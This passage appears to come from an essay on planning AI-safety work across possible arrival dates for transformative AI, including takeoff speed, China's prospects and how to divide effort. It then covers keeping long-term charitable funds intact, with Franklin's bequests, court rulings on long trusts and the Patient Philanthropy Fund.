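The optimist and the pessimist both think early arrival is more dangerous, but each should focus on the scenario where their estimate of the risk is closer to 50%. That means early arrival for the optimist and late arrival for the pessimist. Someone who puts the risk at 40% if AI arrives early and 10% if it arrives late would focus on early arrival, as the optimist should.

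The curve assumes that a given effort moves humanity equally far along it at either date, which is unlikely when the field is growing. It also describes one large problem that people either solve or don't. If the danger is instead several separate problems, each of which could cause a catastrophe, solving one achieves little unless people solve the rest too. That would strengthen the pessimist's case for a date that leaves people time to solve them all.

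### How much depends on China

Taylor and MacAskill say that China's growing influence is the main reason a late arrival would lead to a worse future. Taylor's first factor shows how this works. In 2027 she gives China a 10% chance, and the United States an 85% chance, of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. She puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China wins and 22% if the United States does. The total risk is

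10% × 50% + 85% × 22% = 23.7%,

which leaves the 76% in the table. In 2045 she gives China a 50% chance and the United States 35%. The American risk falls to 7%, but the total is still 27.5% because China is so much more likely to win.

To see how much China matters, suppose it were no more likely to lead in 2045 than in 2035. We can model this roughly by giving 2045 the same figures as 2035 for concentration of power and for good enough values. MacAskill's total for 2045 then rises from 0.042 to 0.065, which is almost the same as his total for 2035 and about 50% higher than for 2027. Taylor's rises only from 0.157 to 0.198, still below the total for 2027.

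The assumption about China therefore largely explains why MacAskill ranks 2045 so low, but not why Taylor does. More than half of her drop between 2035 and 2045 comes from reflection and bargaining. She links that partly to open societies having better prospects in 2035, which could again involve China, but she also worries about AI spreading ideas that corrupt people's values. MacAskill mentions that a Chinese victory might help here, because state control of information could protect people from such ideas.

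Others have also expected China's chances to improve over time. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Simeon Campos, posting as simeon_c (2022), was 85% confident that China was more likely to lead if AGI came after 2030 than before, and 80% confident that some governments would have joined the race by then. The first figure is his confidence that China's chances would be better after 2030, not the probability that China would be ahead.

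Recent evidence on that trend is mixed. In October 2026, the state-run newspaper China Daily put the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models at about 3%, the smallest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). By late November, Chinese models were at risk of falling up to nine months behind, according to Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). Parekh's *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) puts the earlier gap at three to six months and attributes the change to American efforts to cut Chinese companies off from smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models used as training data.

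A wider gap supports the assumption that an American company will be first if TAI arrives in 2027, but supports it much less if TAI arrives in 2045. Chinese analysts cited in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) expect demand for affordable AI to speed up the move to chips made in China. Taylor and MacAskill think a strong domestic chip industry could put China ahead later, so controls that slow China down now could still help it in the long run.

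Taylor's less certain assumption is that the danger from a Chinese victory stays at about 50% while the danger from an American one falls by two-thirds as institutions get better prepared. Either country could have a very different government in 20 years. If the two risks were equal in 2045, which country won would no longer affect this factor.

### Whether a late takeoff would be slow

Taylor and MacAskill give two reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AI arrives late. The first is that the same difficulties could both delay AI's arrival and slow its takeoff. If each improvement in AI takes more work than expected, researchers will need longer to automate AI research, and AI will then need longer to improve itself.

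The second reason comes from *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), which distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: improving AI software, designing better chips and producing more chips. AI will probably automate the software work first, and new software takes the least time to produce. Chip production will probably come last, and it is slow because it requires new factories. If better software alone is enough for explosive progress, TAI could arrive early and take off fast. If AI also has to automate chip production, TAI would take longer to arrive and to take off.

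This could also make a single winner less likely. Davidson and colleagues expect a software-driven explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and one that needs the whole chip industry to spread it across many countries. MacAskill allows for this by lowering his estimate of the chance that any country gains a decisive advantage, from 90% in 2027 to 60% in 2045. Taylor's figures fall only from 95% to 85%, so she may be overstating the danger from a late arrival.

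The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives some support to the link between early arrival and fast takeoff. The group ran many simulations and tested whether improvements in AI's research judgement alone would make progress accelerate. In 17% of all runs, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took less than about 70% as long as the one before. Among runs where a superhuman AI coder arrived in 2027, the share was 35%. But part of this link comes from the modellers' assumption that AI which improves quickly at coding will also tend to improve quickly at research judgement.

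Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, isn't sure the link is real. The longer TAI takes, the more computing power companies will have accumulated by the time somebody finds a method that works. The first working method will probably be wasteful, so there will also be plenty of room to make it more efficient. On this view, a late takeoff could be extremely fast.

If Kokotajlo is right, late arrival loses several of its advantages. Governments would have less warning, and funders would have little time to hire AI workers before those workers became too powerful to control. Taylor's table would change little, because raising the American risk of extreme concentration of power in 2045 from 7% back to 22% lowers her first factor by only about five percentage points. The effect on takeover risk could be much larger, which would weaken the case for aiming at a 2045 arrival in work on improving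 the future.

The cause of the delay probably determines which view is right. If AI is late because every step is difficult, progress should remain slow after AI takes over the research. If researchers are missing one crucial idea while companies keep building data centres, finding that idea could set off very rapid change. A treaty that paused the training of new models but not chip production would create the same danger when it ended, so negotiators who want a slow takeoff would need to limit chip production too.

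## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

To decide how much effort to aim at each possible arrival date, planners can multiply the importance of that period by the leverage their work would have in it. In *Timelines to what?* (June 2026), tlevin gives the example of someone who wants to work in AI policy. They can take a job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree, during which they would do no useful policy work. The degree would make their work 40% more valuable each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that.

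### One degree, three answers

Suppose first that the applicant plans around a single median date for transformative AI (TAI), the end of 2033. Starting immediately gives seven years of work before then. Starting after the degree gives five years, each worth 1.4 times as much, which is also equivalent to seven.

A single date ignores the chance that TAI comes much earlier or later. tlevin also thinks arrival is the wrong event to count, because people will make some of the decisions that determine how AI turns out years before TAI arrives, and others afterwards, when they choose how to use it. Ryan Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031, but he expects only 15% of what matters about these decisions to be settled before 2029. tlevin took Greenblatt's figures for four periods, multiplied each by a guess at leverage,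 and rescaled the results to total 100%.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Someone who takes the job now can influence decisions in the first three periods, which scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 on decision importance alone. The student misses everything before 2029 and scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, slightly more than the job. With the adjusted weights, the job scores 87 and the degree about 60.

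How large would the benefit of the degree have to be? If it raises the value of later work by a fraction b, and work before 2029 has m times the leverage of work in 2029–2036, the degree is better when

(1 + b) × 45 > 15m + 45, or b > m/3.

With tlevin's multiplier (m) of 3, the degree would have to double the value of later work to break even. If work before 2029 has no extra leverage (m = 1), a 33% boost is enough. A degree that provides a 40% boost falls short once m exceeds 1.2, so a fairly small advantage for early work rules it out.

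Both multipliers are guesses, but the 1/3 doesn't affect the choice, because the degree makes no difference after 2036. If the degree's benefits lasted longer, the break-even boost would fall from 100% to 77%, or to 53% if work after 2036 also had as much leverage as work in 2029–2036. A 40% boost would be too small in either case.

The forecast matters as much as the multiplier. If 60% of decision importance still comes by the end of 2036, but only 7% comes before 2029, the degree breaks even at a multiplier of 3. Toby Ord's forecast, which gives TAI about a 10% chance of arriving by early 2029, would be close to that break-even point if the important decisions come a little later than the technology.

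Studying part-time could also change the answer, since a student who managed 60% of a normal policy workload during the degree would break even. But the example leaves out the two years of experience gained by the person who starts work immediately. The calculation is also for one person and assumes everyone else's choices stay the same. If every applicant used the same numbers, nobody would take the degree, and trained people would be scarce in 2033.

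### Early work now, late work later

Even someone who expects TAI to be late may have reason to work on early arrival first. Only people working today can affect what happens in 2028, while many others will have time to prepare for 2045. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put numbers on this. He compared AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in the 50 years after that, assuming logarithmic returns to all the work people do beforehand:

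value of early work ÷ value of late work = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (total late work ÷ total early work).

Relevance is how well people today can tell what will help. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

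That holds for work that nobody builds on. In Cotton-Barratt's other model, work attracts more work, so the comparison depends only on the probabilities and the amount of work already done on each problem, not on the arrival date. The median estimates give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. The individual estimates varied so much that the ratio in the first model ranges from 0.12, using the lowest figure for every factor, to 153, using the highest.

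A lognormal curve fitted to Ord's forecast now gives about a 62% chance of TAI in the next 20 years and 24% in the following 50, a ratio of 2.6 compared with 0.22 earlier. If the other medians still held, both models would now favour early arrival. But the early period runs to 2046, so this is little help to someone choosing between 2028 and 2040, which both fall within it.

Delaney adds that switching from short timelines to long ones is easier than the reverse, because people who turn out to have more time can use some of it to make a new plan. One such delay loses little value. Suppose a team does urgent work for three years, then starts a 15-year project in 2030 instead of 2027. If TAI has a constant yearly chance of arriving and its median arrival date is 20 years away, the delay lowers the project's expected value by 10%.

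But the same argument will apply in 2030, when TAI may still be three years away and urgent work will still look urgent. After five such delays, the project has lost 40% of its value. A field that reasons this way at every review could postpone slow work indefinitely, like the donor who always does better by investing for another year.

Some slow work also has to start early, because adding people later won't speed it up. Doubling the number of civil service recruits in 2040 would not produce anyone with 15 years' experience by 2045. Taylor and MacAskill write in Forethought's note on leverage that not all work for late arrival can be "costlessly deferred". The sequencing argument is convincing for research that a team could do equally well in 2035, and for plans that depend on which companies are leading by then. It is much weaker for training people and for building institutions and relationships.

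Putting early arrival first also loses less if the work is still useful later. Taylor and MacAskill point out that urgent research builds a community that could turn to other problems if TAI is late. A commenter on the EA Forum edition of Forethought's *Broad Timelines* thinks work aimed at early arrival generally transfers well and does little harm if TAI takes longer, whereas work designed for late arrival is less useful if TAI comes early.

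On LessWrong, a commenter replying to Forethought's essay disputed the claim about harm, arguing that companies such as Anthropic use the prospect of early arrival to justify moving to the front of the field and then pushing it forward. Another commenter answered that the companies would do this whatever reasons they gave, and that their staff have little power over it. The objection still applies to outsiders who fund or support those companies for the sake of safety. If their help speeds up AI, their preparation for early arrival makes it more likely. Monitoring today's models or drafting emergency plans carries much less of this risk.

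### Hedging or betting

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival from betting on it. Hedging means devoting somewhat more effort to early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. Betting means planning as though transformative AI will arrive early. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. People who already work on AI risk hedge strongly, and he suspects that some are betting.

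He compares a government to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. Some experts say it could erupt within a year, and others say it will take at least ten. The mayor should prepare an evacuation plan for the first case and start building earthworks to divert the lava for the second. It would be irresponsible to choose whichever forecast is more convenient. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord calls governments' neglect of early arrival a bigger mistake than specialists' overconfidence. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, finds it even stranger that some people in government expect powerful AI soon, yet this seems to have almost no effect on what they do.

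Ord has little evidence about specialists. He sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but says it is hard to know the full range of work. The EA Forum commenter who thought urgent work transfers well also argued that most people should concentrate on short timelines. The commenter gives about a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, while Ord gives TAI a 20% chance in that period. These thresholds differ, but much of the disagreement about how to divide effort probably comes from different expectations about timing.

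Another commenter on Forethought's essay denied that specialists hedge well against early arrival. The commenter thought that too many people are trying to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims its makers intend, and too few are trying to delay AI, and that reports on other problems almost never discuss how to solve them if TAI came soon. This is a useful correction, because many people in a field can expect TAI within five years while much of their work would take ten to have any effect.

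Nobody seems to have measured how the effort is split, though Delaney suggests that someone should. tlevin's impression is that the AI safety field is probably not far from the leverage-adjusted weights. A commenter on Delaney's essay proposed a grid with types of work down the side, arrival dates across the top, and a rating of high, medium or low leverage in each cell. Comparing this grid with a count of staff and money would show which dates are short of both. The count should classify projects by when their work will be useful, because their staff's forecasts are a poor guide to that.

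### A portfolio for the field, a speciality for each person

Diminishing returns give a community, but not an individual, a reason to spread effort across possible arrival dates. The tenth person preparing for a given date usually adds more than the thousandth. If returns are logarithmic, the best share of people for each date equals that date's weight. A field of 1,000 people would then assign 150 to the years before 2029 if it weighted dates by decision importance alone, and 440 if it used tlevin's adjusted weights.

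The larger figure is probably too high, because part of the threefold multiplier reflects how few people are working on the problem now, and that advantage shrinks as the field moves more people to it. For the years after 2036, the same two rules give 400 people and 130, both well above zero.

An individual who tried to copy this portfolio would achieve little, because half a doctorate and half a year in an emergency planning team may be worth less than completing either one. Ord proposes that governments and the safety community make sure somebody is preparing for every plausible date, while each person does what they are best placed to do. People who can achieve something now should continue, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or reach an influential position over ten years should take it.

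Under the rule b > m/3, two people who agree about when TAI will arrive can still have reason to choose differently, because the degree would help one more than the other. If it would triple the value of a 22-year-old's later work, it is worth taking unless work before 2029 has more than six times the leverage of later work. An experienced official who would gain only 10% from it should stay in the job unless early work has less than about a third of the leverage of later work, and hardly anyone believes it has that little.

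Some people and projects have little to offer if TAI comes soon. One reader of Forethought's essay was heartened by Ord's case for slow projects, because a college student who gives up a career to try to stop superintelligent AI gets only one attempt, and it may come at the wrong time. Ord sees no point in starting a European alternative to American AI if TAI is two years away, but thinks it could be the most important project of all if TAI is ten years away.

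Specialising works only if people do not all choose the same speciality. A student who reads repeated appeals to drop everything for urgent work cannot see how many others have just done so. Funders and career advisers see far more of these decisions, and can steer people towards the arrival dates that too few are preparing for.

### Actions that backfire if AI comes late

Some work is useful whenever TAI arrives. In *Import AI 405*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) lists several "no regret" policies: independent testing of AI models, government monitoring of AI's economic effects, better security at AI companies, and investment in chip factories and electricity. He had advocated all of these but thought they would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. Stronger measures could help in that case but do harm if powerful AI came later.

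| Measure | Benefit if powerful AI is near | Cost if it is far off |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme security at AI companies | Fewer thefts and insider threats | Slow progress and miserable staff; companies may later abandon security they find onerous |
| Compulsory outside testing before release | Testers may catch a dangerous model | Expensive delays and a backlash against regulation |
| Loud warnings and demonstrations of misuse | Policymakers may act in time | Policymakers may ignore later warnings |

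The line between the two groups depends on what a person worries about. Anyone who wants to delay AI could well regret helping to build more chip factories, whenever transformative AI arrives. Clark's company would also bear part of the cost of compulsory testing, and testing can prevent ordinary harm from models that are far from transformative. Legislators could limit the regret by passing a law that expires after five years unless they renew it.

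Loud warnings are harder to take back. They may also give criminals ideas, a danger at any date. If p is the chance that powerful AI comes soon enough to vindicate a warning, the warning is worth giving when

p × benefit if right > (1 − p) × loss if wrong.

At Ord's 20% chance of TAI within five years, the benefit has to be more than four times the loss. At even odds, it only has to exceed the loss. A warning about possible extinction may easily pass either test if policymakers act on it, but if they do nothing, the benefit is zero and the loss remains.

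Cotton-Barratt foresaw this problem in 2015, when he suggested more work on early arrival. He wrote that if that work grew too large and sounded too confident, it might look silly when the danger did not appear on schedule, and make it harder to win attention for a late arrival. He thought people could guard against this. *AI 2027* shows how difficult that is. Ord expects the field to lose some credibility in 2027 because of the scenario's title. In the replies to Forethought's essay, one of the scenario's authors explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that changing the date in a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work.

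One commenter on that exchange thought the authors should have chosen a date between 2028 and 2030, so that the public would not dismiss them so soon. Another thought it prudent to warn people about a serious danger even if it is less than 50% likely to come that early. Ord suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters cannot rule out TAI before 2030 and expect it before 2040. This wording would remain true if TAI had not arrived by 2030, but it is less likely to make anyone act this year. Officials who hear only the later dates may also be unprepared if TAI comes early.

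Compromises with people in power carry a similar risk. A safety group that sets aside its principles to please the current administration or the leading AI company may gain influence quickly. But if TAI arrives in 2038, the group will have to deal with different leaders, who may remember what it said to their predecessors.

### When to change the split

The sequencing argument can justify urgent work forever unless planners agree on conditions for changing course. In his August interview, Ord names one possible sign. If larger models have not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, better algorithms alone may not be enough to reach AGI. Planners could also watch for several signs that would appear sooner.

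| Observation | Change in effort |
|---|---|
| AI has not automated AI research by the end of 2028 | Move some direct work towards later dates |
| Estimates of how much AI speeds up research stay flat for two years | Move more of it |
| Expert reviewers regularly accept open-ended research done by AI alone | Move direct work towards the next few years |
| Growth in the computing power used for AI slows sharply | Move towards later dates |
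| The United States and China agree on limits that each can verify | Move towards later dates, but keep an emergency reserve |
| No extremely powerful AI exists by 2035 | Make late arrival the main case |

Computing power is a useful sign because some of its past growth cannot be repeated. Ord notes that companies spent more money each year and took over chip capacity previously used for other purposes. Once they have used up that capacity, computing power can grow further only as new factories are built.

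A verified agreement needs the reserve because many developers could end up just below the limit, ready to race if it were lifted. Ord raises this concern about a moratorium on superintelligence. He also thinks a long-lasting ban could become normal and easier to maintain, so the reserve might shrink over time.

If a forecast date passes without transformative AI, that is weaker evidence of a late arrival than it seems. Greenblatt's forecast gives a 25% chance that AI will automate AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. If it has not happened by September 2028, the forecast implies a 33% chance that it will happen by March 2031 (25 of the remaining 75 points). That is higher than the 25% for the period up to September 2028, so someone who still trusted the forecast would have no reason to relax.

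A missed date is a reason to shift effort because it changes which forecasters deserve trust. Suppose a planner gives equal credit to a forecaster who puts a 70% chance on automated AI research by the end of 2027 and a sceptic who puts 5% on it. If it doesn't happen, the planner should trust the sceptic about three times as much as the other forecaster. If the bolder forecast had been only 25%, the planner should trust the sceptic only about 1.3 times as much. Planners should therefore write down before the date what each forecaster expects, then move effort in proportion to how badly the less accurate forecast did.

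*Broad Timelines* advises people who take late arrival seriously to spend less time following which company is ahead. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that work which depends on every small change in the forecasts is probably too fragile to be worth starting. Its author lobbies for an indefinite pause on the most advanced AI, and that work is useful over an unusually wide range of arrival dates. The master's degree is a fair counterexample, since it is an ordinary, sensible option and yet a moderate change in the forecast can reverse the decision to take it. But an applicant makes that choice once, whereas an organisation that reassigned its staff every time a new model came out would finish very little.

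Most organisations would need to review the split only every two or three years, with slow projects guaranteed a minimum share that no review can cut. The minimum protects projects such as training programmes from cuts after several alarming years in a row, and staff can plan around it. Effort on direct research and campaigning can change more freely, because people can start and stop this work within months.

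Several of these signs may first appear inside AI companies. Ord thinks it unlikely that transformative AI already exists in secret, but says he cannot entirely rule it out. Outsiders can follow a plan based on the speed of AI research only if someone independent can measure that speed, so access for outside evaluators needs to come before most of the other items on either list.

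## Keeping money and purpose intact for decades

Donors who set money aside for the 2040s need the money to last, and they need trustees who will still want to spend it as intended. A government may seize the fund or tax it heavily, managers may invest it badly or steal it, and a court may forbid the plan. Trustees may gradually drop the original aims (value drift), or their institution may close. Each of these is unlikely in any one year, but the chance that at least one will happen grows over decades.

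### What a small yearly risk adds up to

Michael Dickens gave rough yearly rates for the main dangers. The table shows the chance of avoiding each one for 30 and 100 years, with a 2% rate for comparison.

| Danger | Yearly rate | Chance of escaping it for 30 years | For 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rich country seizes everyone's assets | At most 0.05% | 98.5% | 95% |
| Any government seizure, including of one fund | 0.1% | 97% | 90% |
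| An institution fails or abandons its aims | 0.5% | 86% | 61% |
| For comparison | 2% | 55% | 13% |
| An individual donor's values change | 10% | 4% | Almost none |

The seizure rate is based on 23 national stock markets. Between 1900 and 2018, only Russia and China seized everything, after communist revolutions and while still fairly poor. Dickens doubled the resulting rate to allow for governments that target particular people or institutions, but suspected that the doubled rate was too high.

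The evidence for the 0.5% rate is much weaker. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that the rate is based on a cursory look at long-lasting foundations from the past thousand years. It happens to match an estimate of how often nations cease to exist. One reader of Dickens's essay objected that many institutions survive for centuries by changing their values, as the Catholic Church has since the 11th century. Counting how many institutions survive therefore understates value drift.

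Dickens puts the total for an institution at 0.5–2.3% a year, including the risks of human extinction and of AI making money worthless. A 2% rate is near the top of that range. Without losses, $1 million invested at 5% a year grows to $4.3 million in 30 years and $131 million in 100. A 2% yearly loss rate cuts the expected sums to $2.4 million and $17 million.

If the 2% is a steady drain, such as high fees, the donor can count on having about $2.4 million after 30 years. If it is a yearly chance of losing everything, there is a 45% chance that nothing will remain. Splitting the money among ten funds leaves the expected total unchanged but reduces the chance of losing all of it to about 0.04%, provided the funds' risks are independent. Ten funds run by members of the same movement could all fail if the movement collapsed.

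Dickens leaves out partial losses, such as the American government forcing citizens to sell their gold below the market price, because he thinks they belong in the expected return. But past returns on shares don't reflect any new taxes on charities. A tax that took a fifth of a 5% annual return would leave a fund 25% smaller after 30 years than it would have been untaxed.

His list also leaves out fraud. A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud after FTX collapsed. The collapse destroyed more than half of the wealth that Cook and Corlouer had counted, whereas losing half at 0.5% a year would take 138 years.

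### Franklin's two funds

The best-known test of a very long charitable investment began in 1790, when Benjamin Franklin died, leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. He got the idea from a French mathematician, Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour, who had mocked American optimism with a story about a man whose small legacy earns interest for 500 years. *Divvying Up Ben* (DeLeon, 1993) reports that Franklin wrote back to thank him for a great idea.

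The cities were to lend the money at 5% to married craftsmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship and could find two citizens to guarantee the loan. Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another hundred years, when it would reach £4,061,000. The city would get about a quarter of that and the state the rest. In the table, his targets are in dollars at the original exchange rate.

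| | Franklin's target for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the first stage | $582,000 | $391,000 (1891) | $172,000 (1907) |
| Left to grow afterwards | $138,000 | $102,000 (1894) | $39,000 (1907) |
| End of the second stage | $18 million | Nearly $5 million | $2.3 million |

The early Boston figures come from *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960), a Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decision, and the Philadelphia figures come from *What "Miracle of Compound Interest"?* and DeLeon. In its first century the Boston fund earned about 4.6% a year instead of 5%, which left it a third below the target.

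Historian Bruce Yenawine told DeLeon that Boston had minimised risk and maximised its proceeds, while Philadelphia had concentrated on lending to individuals. That explains Boston's early lead but not the later growth rates. Unless these records omit some withdrawals, Philadelphia's remaining money grew by almost 5% a year after 1907, and Boston's by about 4% a year after 1894. Boston finished with twice as much only because it started the second stage so far ahead.

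Cautious investment cost Boston's fund far more than any seizure did. From 1827 to 1931, most of its money was with a single insurance company. If the $102,000 left in the fund in 1894 had earned 7% a year, it would have reached about $65 million by 1989. The actual sum that year was $4.6 million, according to Yenawine's *Benjamin Franklin and the Invention of Microfinance*. Between 1959 and 1989 the fund roughly tripled, but American prices rose more than fourfold, so it lost over a quarter of its purchasing power.

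Boston's fund stopped lending long before its money ran out. In the first few years the managers lent almost the whole fund, but the number of qualified applicants was already falling by 1811. By 1836 less than 6% of the money was on loan to craftsmen, and the last loan was made in 1886. Apprenticeships had declined, and few young men could find guarantors. Franklin's plan to help craftsmen was in trouble within 20 years, about as long as a donor today might wait for TAI.

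Philadelphia kept lending to hundreds of people, though in the last 50 years most of the loans were for home mortgages. Yenawine thought this was closer to what Franklin had wanted, but in his dissertation, *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (1995), he criticised the managers in both cities for failing to keep the money on loan.

Both cities then argued over how to spend what was left. Philadelphia's mayor suggested a party with the entertainers Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin, and the city planned to use its share to promote tourism. After a public outcry, a judge directed most of the money towards training young people in trades and applied sciences.

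In Boston, a technical school founded with the first payment had been trying to get the rest since 1958. In 1960 the state's highest court refused to end the trust early. In December 1993 it awarded the money to the city and state, as Franklin had asked. Nealon (1993) quoted a state lawyer who said the ruling would show donors "that their wishes will be carried out." The legislature then passed a law giving the money to the school.

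### Two trusts that courts overruled

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, wanted to show that invested money could eventually replace taxes. Between 1945 and 1955 he put modest sums into five trusts meant to run for 500 to 1,000 years. Most of the income would accumulate, and Pennsylvania would receive everything at the end. By one estimate the trusts had grown to more than $12 million when their trustees asked a court whether the plan was legal.

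In *Trust of Holdeen* (1979), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania confirmed that the instructions to accumulate had been void from the day Holdeen signed them. Pennsylvania, the intended beneficiary, lost its claim to the accumulated income, which went to the Unitarian Universalist Association because Holdeen had named it to receive any income he could not lawfully save. A donor planning a long trust would be wise to name a similar fallback recipient.

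In 1928 the British banker Gaspard Farrer anonymously gave about £500,000 to start the National Fund, which was to grow until it could pay off the entire national debt. He made the gift only after Parliament had passed an exception to the law against very long trusts. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the nation's finances, hoped others would follow Farrer's example.

Farrer's plan failed because the debt it was meant to pay off kept growing. His gift equalled about 0.007% of the debt in 1928. By January 2022, helped by a later legacy, the fund held about £600 million, or 0.026% of a debt of nearly £2.3 trillion. The fund had grown faster than the debt, but at that pace it would have needed almost 600 more years to catch up.

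The trustee of Farrer's National Fund asked the court to let it use the money to support charities across the United Kingdom. In *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd* (2022), the England and Wales High Court instead sent the money to the Treasury to reduce the national debt immediately. The Court of Appeal agreed, according to Civil Society's *Appeal to redistribute National Fund's £600m to charities fails* (2023). After 94 years, the fund could pay off about one part in 3,800 of the debt.

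Someone setting up a fund for TAI could repeat Farrer's mistake by telling trustees to wait until they can pay for all the safety research the world needs. A better instruction would let them spend when a specified warning appears, and require them to spend or transfer the money if it hasn't appeared by a fixed date.

### What the law allows

The traditional rule against perpetuities stops people from controlling property indefinitely after their death. A private gift must take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the donor made it. Charitable trusts can usually last forever, but courts consider separately whether they can save their income for a long time.

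American courts generally allow a charity to accumulate income for a "reasonable" period. According to the later opinion in *Whelan Estate*, Pennsylvania's highest court struck down a 400-year plan in 1964 even though the legislature had exempted charities from its limits on accumulation. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court accepted Franklin's 200-year plan in 1914 but said it would redirect a trust rather than allow an "unduly prolonged" accumulation. A wait of 20 or 30 years is much shorter than either plan.

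English law is stricter. The Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 generally lets charitable trusts accumulate income for only 21 years, unless the donor chose their own lifetime as the period, or a court or the Charity Commission allows longer. The limit applies to income such as dividends, but not to rises in share prices. A charitable trust founded now could lose its power to save dividends in the late 2040s, when a fund meant for a late arrival of transformative AI might still need it.

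A US private foundation, which gets its money from a few donors, must pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year or face a heavy tax. If a $10 million foundation earns 5% a year, after 20 years it will have paid out about $10 million and will still hold about $10 million. Without the payout, it would hold $26.5 million. At a 7% return, it would hold about $15 million with the payout and $39 million without it.

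The tax agency can let a foundation set money aside for a specific project, but the exception is narrow, as a 1973 opinion, *Hermann Trust*, shows. The foundation must expect to spend the money within five years, and the project must benefit from saving the money first. The exception might cover a museum building but not a general reserve for the 2040s.

Congress could also raise the 5% payout requirement. *Pay It Forward?* (Galle, 2016) used more than 200,000 yearly records from foundations and found that they earned about twice as much as industry-funded studies had claimed. Galle argued that the law could therefore require a much higher payout. He also thought the public got too little in return for the tax deduction, which donors receive in full immediately even if the foundation spends the money centuries later.

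Laws in more than a dozen states presume that managers have been careless if they spend more than about 7% of a restricted endowment in a year, and Galle found that these laws slowed spending. A fund meant to pay out most of its money within months of a warning would exceed that threshold, so donors should give managers explicit permission to spend everything.

Donor-advised funds avoid the 5% rule. A donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction at once and then recommends grants whenever they like. The sponsor legally owns the money but usually follows the donor's advice, because ignoring it would drive other donors away. Such a fund is therefore the easiest American way to save for decades, but it depends on the sponsor's policies and on Congress not changing the rules, which Galle wanted it to tighten.

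### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to give to charity, launched a fund for very long-term saving in November 2021 with $1 million from its first supporters. The fund now has $3,249,320 invested, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page.

The fund is a special trust within Founders Pledge's British charity. A committee of five decides on grants, and one member is Phil Trammell, whose research inspired the project. The money is in a low-cost global stock index fund. Founders Pledge pays all the running costs for now, a substantial subsidy because even one employee's salary would take a few per cent of the fund each year.

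The committee may make a large grant when "an extraordinary time, need, or opportunity arises", but it has not yet done so. It makes one small grant a year for practice. The four grants up to September 2025 totaled about $12,000 and supported work on nuclear security, other catastrophic risks, British policy on AI and biotechnology, and METR's measurements of AI progress.

This spending test is flexible enough to avoid Farrer's problem, but outsiders can't easily use it to tell whether the committee has waited too long. All five members also have ties to effective altruism or closely related research. They understand the fund's purpose, but their values might change if the movement's did.

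The fund is growing more slowly than its founders hoped. In *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024), Founders Pledge hoped to reach $10 million within a couple of years. The fund is supposed to become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. To reach $10 million by November 2031, it would have to grow by about 25% a year, including new donations. If it falls short, it will continue to depend on the health and goodwill of Founders Pledge.

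If the fund grew 5% a year with no new gifts, it would hold about $8 million in 2045. That could pay for a small research group for several years but would add little to the billions that AI company staff have pledged. The money would be most useful if other donors had already spent theirs or abandoned the cause.

The 2024 review also claimed that investing a donation patiently could multiply it by 750,000, which is the result of 7% annual growth over two centuries. Franklin's Boston fund grew about 4,400-fold in nearly the same time, before adjusting for inflation and assuming its managers made only the planned withdrawal. The review acknowledged that many donors now expected advanced AI sooner, and advised those who saw AI as urgent to split their giving between this fund and one that spends immediately.

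### People leave faster than money disappears

Movements lose people much faster than well-run funds lose money. Dickens compared several sources on members of effective altruism, and all of them suggested that about 10% drift away each year. At that rate, 35% of today's members would remain after 10 years and 12% after 20. A movement of 1,000 people would have to recruit 100 a year to stay the same size, and 300 to grow by 20%.

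Applying the same constant annual departure rate to everyone is probably too pessimistic about the most committed people. Suppose half of a movement's members have a 20% chance of leaving each year and the other half have a 2% chance. The movement loses 11% of its members in the first year, but a third of the original members remain after 20 years, almost all of them from the more committed half. If everyone had an 11% chance of leaving each year, only a tenth would remain. Surveys that follow the same people for a decade would therefore be much more useful than another estimate of how many leave in a year.

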